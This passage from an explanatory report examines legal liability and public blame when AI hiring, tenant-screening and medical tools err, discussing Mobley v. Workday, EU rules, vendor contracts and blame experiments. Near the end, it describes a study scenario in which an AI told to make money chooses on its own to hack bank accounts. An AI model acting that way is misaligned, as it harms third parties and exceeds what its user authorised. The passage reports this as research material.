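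The first objection is the most important for hiring. The agency rule would stop the employer from blaming the software, but it wouldn't give applicants a general right to an accurate decision. They don't have that right when a person decides either.

### Comparing the two modes

A group of applicants may find it easier to prove an automated error. If 150 people lost their chance in mode B because of the career-break problem, evidence that nobody tested for it could support all of their claims, whereas in mode A the employer can argue about how carefully the recruiter read each application.

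The table compares the modes for an employer in the EU or UK, assuming that the recruiter in mode A has meaningful involvement.

| | Mode A: a person decides | Mode B: no person decides |
|---|---|---|
| **What the applicant must prove in a claim based on fault** | The recruiter or employer was careless, and a careful review would probably have changed the result | The employer was careless in choosing, testing, setting up or monitoring the tool, and this caused the rejection |
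| **What they must prove if fault isn't required** | The decision broke a rule, such as a ban on indirect discrimination | The same, or that the employer broke the rules on automated decisions |
| **Whom they would usually sue first** | The employer | The employer |
| **How far one error spreads** | A recruiter's slip affects one applicant, but a flaw in the tool can affect everyone whose rejection the recruiter fails to correct | A flaw affects every similar applicant until someone notices |
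| **What they can demand** | Access to their personal data and any remedy the law provides, but no special right to a second human decision | The same, plus an explanation, a chance to contest the decision and review by a person. In the EU, they may also be able to challenge the automation itself |

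## When does the vendor have to pay?

The applicant with the three-year career break would usually sue the employer, but the error began in the vendor's model. The vendor can end up paying for it in three ways:

- The applicant sues the vendor directly. The two have no contract, so the applicant needs a law that gives them a right against the vendor, such as a ban on discrimination.
- The employer compensates the applicant and then tries to recover the money from the vendor under their contract.
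- A regulator fines the vendor or makes it change the product, in which case the applicant may get nothing.

Regulators sometimes act against the supplier rather than its customers. The US Justice Department sued Meta over algorithms that let advertisers target housing ads by protected characteristics. Under a 2022 settlement, Meta had to develop a new system for delivering these ads, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But US federal agencies have since retreated from such cases. Under an April 2025 executive order, they must give low priority to practices that harm a protected group unintentionally. Vendor liability in the United States therefore depends largely on private lawsuits, in which vendors usually argue that the customer made the decision.

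### Mobley v. Workday

Employers use Workday's software to collect and screen job applications. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) sets out his allegations, which the judge had to assume were true at that stage.

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, and every employer had turned him down. One job, at Hewlett Packard, asked for the same qualifications as the contract role he was already doing there. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., which suggests that nobody read his application.

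The federal discrimination laws Mobley relied on apply to employers and employment agencies but don't mention software vendors, so he had to show that Workday was one or the other. He first called it an employment agency. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that claim in January 2024 because he hadn't plausibly alleged that Workday was sufficiently involved in procuring employees, as Law and the Workplace (2024), a legal blog, explains. Mobley tried again with more detail, but in July she rejected the theory for good because procuring workers means finding them, and Mobley had found each job himself before he reached Workday's software.

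His other theory, that Workday was the employers' agent, succeeded. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that this covers an outside company when employers have delegated one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. She saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same job.

She tested the point by imagining a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who went to a historically Black college. Its customers don't know this, so they haven't discriminated intentionally. Unless the vendor can be liable as their agent, it seems that nobody can be liable for intentional discrimination.

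Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool harms a group isn't the same as intending the harm. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, the US term for indirect discrimination, which doesn't require intent.

### From one applicant to a nationwide case

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people join by opting in. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday from September 2020 onwards. They qualify only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them but did not recommend them, and either passed the result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

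Workday argued that its AI couldn't reject anyone without some participation by the employer. Lin replied that Mobley had accused it of participating in decisions, which is broader than making them alone. If the AI rated an applicant's skills as a "low" match, that could count as withholding a recommendation even though a recruiter made the choice. On this reasoning, a vendor may be liable even when a person makes the final decision. But the test at this stage was lenient, roughly whether the claims were plausible, and the order mainly let the plaintiffs notify other applicants.

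Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period. This figure is a poor guide to the size of the case because it counts applications rather than people, and includes applications from people of all ages and from people no AI had scored. By November 2026, just over 15,000 people had joined the case.

On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that the plaintiffs, including those who live outside California, could also use the state's discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. What may matter more to vendors is that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct under that law, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood point out in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Workday's liability therefore doesn't depend on first proving that its customers are liable.

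Lin also let one plaintiff argue that the tools treat medical leave and signs of treatment as stand-ins for disability. Fellows (2026) gives employment gaps as another example in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*. The applicant in the hiring example could make the same argument if their career break was for cancer treatment.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate or whether the company actually acted as an agent. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims based on age, according to Law360's case page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On 10 November Workday asked her to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for a class action covering race, sex and disability as well as age. She is due to hear both matters on 9 March 2027.

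Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features, and there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

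That comparison makes it harder to blame the AI for any one rejection. It doesn't show that the AI treats age groups equally, because most applications fail with or without AI. A better test would be whether older applicants fared worse relative to younger ones with the features on than with them off. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include applicants' ages.

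### Can an employer control an agent it can't see into?

An agent normally acts under the control of the person or company it represents. Employers can't see the rules inside a vendor's model, so it seems odd to say they control it. A vendor could therefore argue that it is an independent contractor and not covered by the discrimination statutes.

The legal scholar Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, answers with the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American judge-made law. It requires four things:

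1. The employer agrees that the vendor will act for it.
2. The vendor acts on the employer's behalf.
3. The vendor is subject to the employer's control.
4. The vendor agrees, or simply does the work.

Only control is in doubt here, and Chang argues that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer can cancel the contract, switch off a feature, audit the results or overrule the tool on a particular applicant. The Restatement also accepts that someone can be an agent while exercising professional judgment that the client has no right to direct. Chang calls it "Functional Control Inversion" when the employer hands over the screening but keeps the power to take it back.

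The argument is convincing but limited, because it makes control very easy to establish. A customer can cancel or switch off almost any software, including a spreadsheet. Whether a vendor is an agent or an ordinary supplier therefore depends mostly on another test, whether the vendor takes part in the decision.

Lin illustrated that distinction with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts people by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't an agent, because the employer supplied the rule and the software only carried it out. Chang turns this into a scale of "decisional weight". A vendor whose software rejects people before anyone reads their files is an agent, and one that supplies a database with no scoring is not. If the software makes recommendations, whether the vendor is an agent depends on how recruiters use them. Chang would treat a recommendation that recruiters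 almost never overrule as a rejection.

In mode B, the screening tool's vendor would probably be an agent on this test. In mode A, whether it is an agent would depend on how carefully the employer's recruiters review applications, so the vendor could be an agent of one customer but not of another that uses the same product. Token review would then increase the vendor's legal risk. To limit that risk, the vendor could make recruiters open each application before they can confirm a rejection.

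Lin's 2025 order puts less emphasis on the recruiters. She said the plaintiffs could jointly test the system's effect on older applicants, however much weight each employer gave the scores. But she was deciding whether their claims were similar enough to proceed as a group. That weight may matter more when a court decides whether a score kept somebody from getting a job.

### Objections to the agent theory

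One objection is that the theory has lost its official support. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, backed Mobley's argument in 2024 but withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025. The Supreme Court also ruled, in *Loper Bright* (2024), that judges must interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. Chang replies that Lin relied on the word "agent" in the statute, not on the Commission's view. *Loper Bright* may even help the theory, because courts normally give an undefined legal term its traditional meaning.

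The federal appeals court above Lin could still disagree with her. In *Miller* (1993), it held that individual supervisors aren't personally liable as agents of their employer. Lin distinguished that case because the court wanted to protect employees with limited resources, a concern that doesn't apply to Workday. The distinction is sensible, but the appeals court hasn't ruled on it.

Vendors also warn that liability could cripple their industry. Chang points out that staffing agencies and recruiters have worked under agency liability for decades, and that suppliers of simple tools would be exempt. The comparison is imperfect because a recruiter's prejudice affects that recruiter's clients, whereas a flaw in software like Workday's, which has more than 11,500 customers, could produce claims from thousands of employers' applicants at once. However, the vendor can correct such a flaw for all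 its customers, which no single customer can do.

The theory also leaves a gap for AI that anyone can download. A company that publishes a model without an agreement with the employers who use it isn't acting for them, so Chang places all the liability on those employers. If our employer had built its screening tool on a free model, the applicant would have no vendor to sue under this theory.

In California, the theory depends less on how the courts of appeal read the word "agent", because state regulations from October 2025 define it. Under that definition, anyone who takes on a task for an employer that employers have usually done themselves is an agent, even if automated software does the work.

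### When the landlord decides

US courts have dealt with the same defence in cases about software that screens tenants, and one of those cases has gone to trial.

In 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move her son, who had been severely disabled in an accident, into her Connecticut apartment. Screening software from CoreLogic reported that he had a disqualifying criminal record, and the building's managers turned him down. The record was an old shoplifting charge that had not led to a conviction, and the software didn't show on-site staff any details.

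CoreLogic argued that landlords had exclusive control over the screening criteria, but in 2019 the judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground. According to IAPP, the court stressed that a vendor has a duty not to sell a product that could cause customers to break housing law, knowingly or not. But after a trial in 2023, the court ruled for CoreLogic on the housing discrimination claims, largely because the landlord's side had chosen the criteria and made the decision. The plaintiffs appealed. CoreLogic's defence failed at first but succeeded once there was evidence, which is a reason not to read too much into Mobley's early victories.

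SafeRent, another screening company, scored rental applicants for landlords. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher that would have paid much of her rent, but her score was too low. The management company told her it didn't accept appeals and couldn't override the result. SafeRent, like CoreLogic, said that the landlord made the decision. In 2023 a judge let the main discrimination claims in her lawsuit proceed. SafeRent settled the next year for about $2.3 million without admitting liability, so no court decided whether Louis was right. The company also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless an independent body had validated the score.

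CoreLogic's customers chose which kinds of criminal record should count, but SafeRent calculated its score with its own undisclosed formula. The screening tool used on the rejected job applicant combines both approaches. The employer's side set the cut-off of 60, while the vendor's model lowered the score for a career break. The applicant would have a better case against the vendor by challenging the treatment of career breaks than by challenging the cut-off.

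### The Eightfold suit

In January 2026, job applicants used credit-reporting law to sue Eightfold, whose AI evaluates candidates for employers. *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*, a summary by the law firm SGR, says they accuse the company of gathering data opaquely and compiling automated "dossiers" without applicants' knowledge. Chang suggests the applicants' lawyers avoided the agent theory because Eightfold only makes recommendations, which recruiters review.

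Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, it is no defence for a vendor that a human made the final decision. The act covers companies that compile reports on people for other companies to use in making decisions. A credit agency must follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, let people see their files and investigate errors they report, even though a bank decides on the loan. The court that cleared CoreLogic of housing discrimination found that it had broken this act in handling a request for the son's file.

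The plaintiffs' difficulty is showing that Eightfold's evaluations are "consumer reports" at all. Their case is stronger if Eightfold adds information from other sources than if it only compares an employer's own applications with the job advertisement.

If they win, applicants wouldn't have to prove discrimination. For a wilful violation, the act allows $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of financial loss. With 10,000 applicants, that comes to between $1 million and $10 million, even if the tool judged every one of them correctly. The act would also help the applicant with the career break, because an employer must give someone a copy of a report before rejecting them over it. The applicant could have seen "experience: low" and disputed it while the job was still open. They would have a right to accurate information, but the act wouldn't require the tool to weigh that information fairly.

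### The EU divides the duties

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, AI that filters job applications is high-risk, and its provider (the vendor) and its deployer have separate duties.

| | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| **Human oversight** | Design the tool so that people can understand its output, overrule it and stop it | Assign people with the training, authority and support to oversee it |
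| **Data** | Examine the training data for bias | Ensure that any input data it controls are relevant |
| **Records** | Build in automatic logs and document how the tool works | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| **Information** | Supply instructions, including the tool's accuracy and known limits | Follow the instructions, and tell applicants that it is using the tool |
| **After the sale** | Monitor performance and correct faults | Monitor use, and report serious risks and incidents |

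These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Adding a recruiter doesn't free the vendor from these duties. The act exempts some tools that don't materially influence decisions, but never those that profile people, and scoring applicants on their suitability is profiling. It also requires vendors to design tools so that reviewers can stay aware of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, since even trained reviewers, like the doctors in Pakistan, can follow wrong advice.

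An employer can itself become the provider if it puts its own name on the tool, substantially modifies it or uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. For example, an employer that licenses a general-purpose chatbot and instructs it to rank CVs may take on the vendor's duties listed in the table as well as its own.

A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The fine goes to the state. The act doesn't give the rejected applicant a right to compensation, so they would need to sue under another law.

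### Defective software and the damage that counts

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so the manufacturer can be strictly liable for harm caused by a defect. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Free open-source software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt.

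Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work
- loss or corruption of data that the owner didn't use for work

Most wrongful decisions cause none of these harms. A rejected job applicant, a customer refused a loan and a driver suspended from an app lose money or an opportunity. The directive's preamble states that financial loss alone, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability. An applicant who developed depression after a wrongful rejection might qualify, but would have to prove that the defect caused the illness. The employer can't use the directive to recover its own losses either.

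A patient whose tumour goes untreated because of a defective AI has a much better chance of compensation, because the directive covers injury. The vendor owes the patient no less if a radiologist also missed the tumour, since the directive doesn't allow someone else's contribution to reduce the manufacturer's liability. The radiologist's role could still affect whether the product was defective. A tool that misses 5% of tumours might be reasonably safe as a second reader with clear warnings, but defective if the vendor sold it as a replacement for radiologists.

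The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. Because these claims could have included discrimination, the proposal might have helped job applicants more than the product rules do. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

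The proposal would have helped mainly in mode B. Its preamble excluded cases where AI only gave advice and a person assessed it and then acted, on the grounds that the harm could be traced to that person in the usual way. But reviewers often adopt wrong advice, so a human decision is weaker evidence of where an error came from than this reasoning implies. Applicants in the EU must now rely on data protection law, EU equality rules and each country's own law on fault.

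### What the contract gives back

Suppose 150 applicants each win £1,000 from the employer because the tool marked them down for career breaks, and the employer also spends £100,000 on lawyers. Its total loss is £250,000. If the employer pays the vendor £40,000 a year and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the employer can recover at most 16% of its loss. A cap of one month's fees would reduce that to about 1%.

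Such caps are normal. National Law Review's *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (2025) cites a study in which 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and only 17% gave a warranty that their product complied with regulations. The article doesn't name the study, but the figures match those published by TermScout, a company that analyses contracts. The 17% is more striking because ordinary software contracts also contain caps. It means that most vendors don't promise that customers can lawfully use the product for the purpose they bought it for.

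A cap binds only the parties to the contract, so the 150 applicants could still sue the vendor for the full amount. But National Law Review also reports that vendors routinely require customers to indemnify them against claims, including discrimination claims. The vendor could then pay the applicants and recover the money from the employer. Even if Mobley wins and the agent theory becomes settled law, these contracts could leave employers paying much of the cost, as long as the employers have the money and courts enforce the clauses.

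Chang regards this as the system working properly, because companies can negotiate who carries which risk. A large bank buying a custom system can do that, but a small employer usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms, and it can't judge the price of a risk it can't measure. English law gives the employer some protection by requiring any limit on liability in those terms to be reasonable, but the employer would have to contest the limit in court after the loss.

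Without a suitable clause, the employer may have no claim against the vendor. In 1981 the US Supreme Court held that an employer liable under the main federal employment discrimination law couldn't make a union share the cost, even if the union was partly responsible. The same reasoning could prevent an employer from making a vendor contribute. An employer that wants protection should therefore ask for an indemnity for discrimination caused by the tool, with a separate and much higher cap. Fellows also advises employers to review what their contracts say about bias testing and audit rights.

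### Insurance with AI taken out

Insurance could cover what the employer can't recover from the vendor, but according to the National Law Review, cyber, professional and general liability policies don't clearly cover discrimination by software. Employment practices insurance, which many larger employers buy, is the most natural fit because it covers discrimination claims by applicants. The vendor doesn't employ the applicants, so it would need a policy that covers claims by its customers' applicants.

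Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. A screening tool that only calculates a score might not fall under Verisk's exclusions, but it would clearly fall under Berkley's.

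An exclusion in the vendor's insurance policy is also a problem for its customers. An indemnity for £250,000 is worth little if a small vendor has no insurance for the claim and no money to pay it.

### Who can reconstruct the decision?

All these claims require evidence of what the AI did, and the company that has to explain a decision often doesn't have it. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, instructions, thresholds or later processing that produced the result. Vendors also update their models, so a system may no longer behave as it did in testing.

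Suppose the applicant asks in October why the employer rejected them in March. The employer finds the CV, the score of 31 and the word "reject" in its records. It runs the CV through the tool again and gets 64, because the vendor updated the model in June. The employer can now see that something was probably wrong in March, but only the vendor could find out what, and only if it kept the old version.

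In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Mobley's lawyers couldn't have the data from Workday's bias tests. Legal privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants, because Workday had no right to obtain that data on demand. Some of the customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it.

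The privilege ruling gives vendors a reason to run bias tests through their lawyers. Workday had mentioned in a fact sheet that it tests for bias, and the judge held that this didn't require it to disclose the results. An employer may therefore read that a vendor tests its tool for bias but never learn what the tests found.

European law goes further in making companies share evidence, but not for most rejected applicants. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. That helps the patient with the missed tumour. The AI Act gives people like the applicant a right to an explanation of the AI's role in the decision, but they have to ask the deployer, which may be as unable to explain the score as the lender in SCHUFA was.

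The employer can solve part of the problem by saving the model version, the score and the cut-off with each application. For the rest, it needs the vendor to promise to keep old versions, rerun disputed cases and explain the results. That promise is much easier to get before the employer signs the contract than after an applicant has sued, because by then an honest explanation from the vendor could be used to show that the vendor should pay.

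## Whom do people blame for the same error?

Blame matters even when nobody sues. A manager who blames the recruiter for a wrong rejection may discipline the recruiter and leave the tool unchanged. An applicant who thinks the employer is using software to avoid responsibility may not accept even a correct rejection. Blame also affects who pays, because US juries usually decide whether someone was careless and how to divide the fault. According to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Colorado's 2026 law, which replaced its AI Act, divides fault between vendors and deployers in the same way in discrimination claims over automated decisions.

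When a person and an AI are both involved in an error, some researchers expect people to blame the nearest human, while others expect them to blame the machine and excuse the human.

### The moral crumple zone

The best-known version of the first prediction comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Elish. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a person working with an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having little control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system at the person's expense. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, this can happen by accident or on purpose.

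Her evidence comes from famous accidents and their media coverage. The Observer's *Moral crumple zones* names the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of an Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and adds the safety driver in the Uber crash. At Three Mile Island, a control panel light suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot suddenly handed control to the crew. Both crews then made serious mistakes, so they deserved some blame, and the dispute is about how much.

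Case studies like these show how a crumple zone can form but not how often one does. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, for example, much of the blame eventually fell on the manufacturer.

### Hiding behind the machine

People also seem to use machines to avoid responsibility. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) describes experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which people lied more for money when they delegated the task to AI than when they did it themselves. They lied most when they gave the AI only a goal or chose its training data, and less when they had to write explicit rules. Vague instructions probably make it easier for people to tell themselves that they never asked for a lie.

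That finding concerns how people behave when they can delegate, not whether others accept the excuse. Bigman and colleagues found that people feel less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a human does, as Leib and colleagues also report. An employer in mode B might therefore face less anger over biased rejections than one whose recruiters made the same rejections.

### A bank employee paired with AI

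The strongest experimental support for the first prediction comes from *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). In four studies, 1,801 people recruited online read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loan applications. The first member was always human, and the second was either an AI system or another human. The story didn't say which member had caused the problem. Participants then divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that the first member was entirely responsible.

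| Study | Whom participants judged, and the error | Paired with AI | Paired with a human | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Themselves, discrimination | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602 people) | An employee, falsified client finances | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | An employee, wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296 people) | Themselves, loans too large to repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
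| 4 (601 people) | An employee, discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Themselves, discrimination | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The effect size *d* is the difference measured in standard deviations. In every comparison, participants assigned the human 7 to 13 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI. This held even when participants imagined themselves as the employee and had an obvious motive to blame the AI.

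The comparison is between an AI partner and a human partner, so it doesn't mean that people always blamed the human more than the AI when the two worked together. In the first study, participants paired with AI put 52% of the responsibility on the AI, but would have put 59% on a colleague.

Nyilasy and colleagues think people see the AI as less free to choose. In the second study, autonomy ratings statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point difference. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their first answer.

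Elish's theory requires the extra responsibility to be unfair, which is harder to judge. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as the neutral answer because the story gave no reason to favour either side. But someone who believes software can't be responsible for anything should give the employee all 100 points, even if they think the employee did nothing wrong. They might have preferred to blame the bank or the vendor, but the scale didn't include either. The researchers also didn't register their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

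### Does "the AI advised it" work as an excuse?

Leib and colleagues measured punishment with real money. They first had 60 people choose whether to keep 100 points or give 40 of them to a charity. Some had read advice to be selfish or to be generous, written by either GPT-4 or a person. A representative sample of 633 Americans then decided whether to punish such choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points, and each point spent took three from the person who had chosen.

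| Before choosing selfishly, the person had received | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 |
| Selfish advice from AI | 4.33 |
| Selfish advice from a human | 4.35 |
| Generous advice from AI | 6.03 |
| Generous advice from a human | 6.21 |

Following selfish advice reduced a selfish person's punishment by about a fifth, whether or not the advice came from AI. The reduction was worth about 13p at the experiment's exchange rate. People who ignored generous advice got a harsher punishment than those who had received no advice.

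When asked directly, participants assigned slightly more of the responsibility for a selfish choice to a human adviser (38%) than to an AI (36%). The difference agrees with Nyilasy and colleagues' results, but participants weren't willing to spend money to act on it. They also had no way to punish the adviser.

The recruiter's situation is different because accepting a wrong rejection is usually a mistake rather than a selfish choice. If the pattern carries over, people would partly excuse a recruiter who followed the tool into an error and would put extra blame on one who wrongly overruled it. That would strengthen the incentive to defer that Albright found among judges.

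### When AI corrects the human

People can also lose trust in a human whose mistake did no harm. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play the role of students choosing courses with an adviser. In some versions, the adviser failed to notice an invalid choice, but every version ended with a correct timetable.

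Without AI, trust was 63.9 out of 100 when the adviser made an error, compared with 84.6 when there was no error. When the adviser asked an AI to check and it found the error, trust was 67.3, compared with 83.3 when there was no error. The gap was smaller with AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Participants did not trust the AI more for finding the error.

In a follow-up, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a simulated ultrasound scan for blood clots. Across both studies, an expert's error lowered average trust in the expert from 79.3 to 68.2, while trust in the AI didn't change significantly. However, participants rated the ultrasound technician as more expert when an AI monitored the scan automatically (5.7 out of 7) than without an AI (4.6). Visible monitoring may therefore improve a professional's reputation, despite the damage from each visible mistake.

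These studies measured trust rather than blame, and the AI was always right. They are most relevant to discipline at work. If the employer's software flags a recruiter's mistakes, a manager may think less of the recruiter even when no applicant was wrongly rejected.

### Who chose the harmful act?

Early research on cars produced conflicting results. In 2020 Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less than the human. Nguyen and colleagues note that Franklin and colleagues found more blame for automated drivers in all the situations they tested.

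*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) helps explain such differences by swapping the roles of human and AI. Participants in the UK and US read about someone hacking bank accounts and rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame one without excusing the other. About 55 people read each of the first two stories in the table, and about 80 read each of the others.

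| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to hack banks, and it did | 87 | 47 |
| The human told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| The AI told the human to hack banks, and the human did | 87 | 57 |
| The AI told the human to make money, and the human chose to hack banks | 94 | 26 |

People mostly blamed whoever had chosen the crime. But acting on orders reduced blame much more for an AI hacker (from 74 to 47) than for a human one (from 94 to 87). Participants probably assumed that a human could have refused.

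This helps reconcile the results of Nyilasy and colleagues with stories in which people blame the AI more. People blame whoever chose the harmful act if they know who it was. Otherwise, as with the bank team, they seem to assume that the human had more freedom to prevent it.

Naming more parties can reduce how much people blame the user. A further version of the story added the AI's developer, who had either ignored worrying security tests or never done them. Participants then blamed the user less, but blame for the AI hardly changed. Blame for the user fell even in the version without tests, where the user had also left the AI unsupervised, which should have made the user look worse. Participants also blamed the user less when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user who had only asked for money then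 got a blame rating of 28 instead of 50.

### Mock jurors judge doctors

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how 2,000 US adults would judge a doctor who followed or rejected an AI's advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors' judgments matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts rather than juries.

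In the story, an AI recommends either a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

| The AI recommended | The doctor | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
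| Standard dose | Followed it | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected it | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose | Followed it | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Rejected it | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The published article gives the 6.07 as 60.07, which must be a misprint on a seven-point scale.)

All three groups judged a doctor who rejected standard advice more harshly than one who followed it. Among US adults the gap was 0.71 points, a little under half a standard deviation. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, whether the doctor followed the advice made little difference. Price, Gerke and Cohen had predicted that the law would penalise doctors who followed unusual advice and protect those who rejected it. These mock jurors seem to have treated the AI's recommendation as a partial justification for departing from standard care.

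The differences were modest, and every average was above the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to find even the lowest-rated decision defensible. Every version included an AI, so the experiment can't show whether doctors would be safer without one. Participants judged only the doctor and couldn't blame the hospital or the vendor.

The evidence about radiologists is less direct. Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, warned that once someone points out an abnormality on a scan, it is hard to convince jurors that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. He was writing before modern AI, but if an AI had marked a tumour that the radiologist missed, the patient's lawyer could easily use the mark to point it out to jurors. If the AI had missed it too, the radiologist could argue that the tumour was hard to see.

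Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible for harm from an AI system. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### What happens when jurors can't blame the AI

Nguyen and colleagues tested whom people blame when they can't blame the AI. They gave 199 US participants two stories each, from a set that included a harmful weight-loss plan and a loss of data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again.

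In the first round, 36% assigned some fault to the AI. In 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on how the researchers calculated it, some of that blame later moved to the user or the victim instead of the company. The range is too wide to tell whether this happened in most cases.

Even a small shift in blame can cost the victim a lot of money. Suppose a juror assigns 30% of the fault to the AI, 60% to the company and 10% to the victim. After learning that the AI's share doesn't count, the juror assigns 75% to the company and 25% to the victim. If the harm was worth $100,000, many states would reduce the victim's compensation by $25,000 instead of $10,000. In the few states that still follow contributory negligence, a victim with any fault gets nothing. Participants who learned about such rules rarely changed their answers enough to affect whether the victim got paid.

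Nguyen and colleagues did not include the vendor as a separate party because they expect companies to settle that division of responsibility by contract. They cite earlier research by Lima and colleagues, in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

### How blame might move from mode A to mode B

None of these experiments compares a recruiter who reviews an AI's recommendations with an AI that rejects applicants by itself. The closest comparison is between two of Carro and Lagnado's stories. In the first, a human carried out the AI's instruction, somewhat like the recruiter in mode A, and blame was 87 for the human and 57 for the AI. In the second, a human gave the AI an innocent goal, somewhat like the manager who sets up mode B, and blame was 50 for the human and 74 for the AI.

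The gap is probably smaller in hiring, because a recruiter who accepts a mistaken recommendation usually thinks it is correct, whereas someone who hacks a bank knows that hacking is wrong. The gap could still plausibly run in the same direction, since the recruiter acts last and could, at least formally, have decided otherwise.

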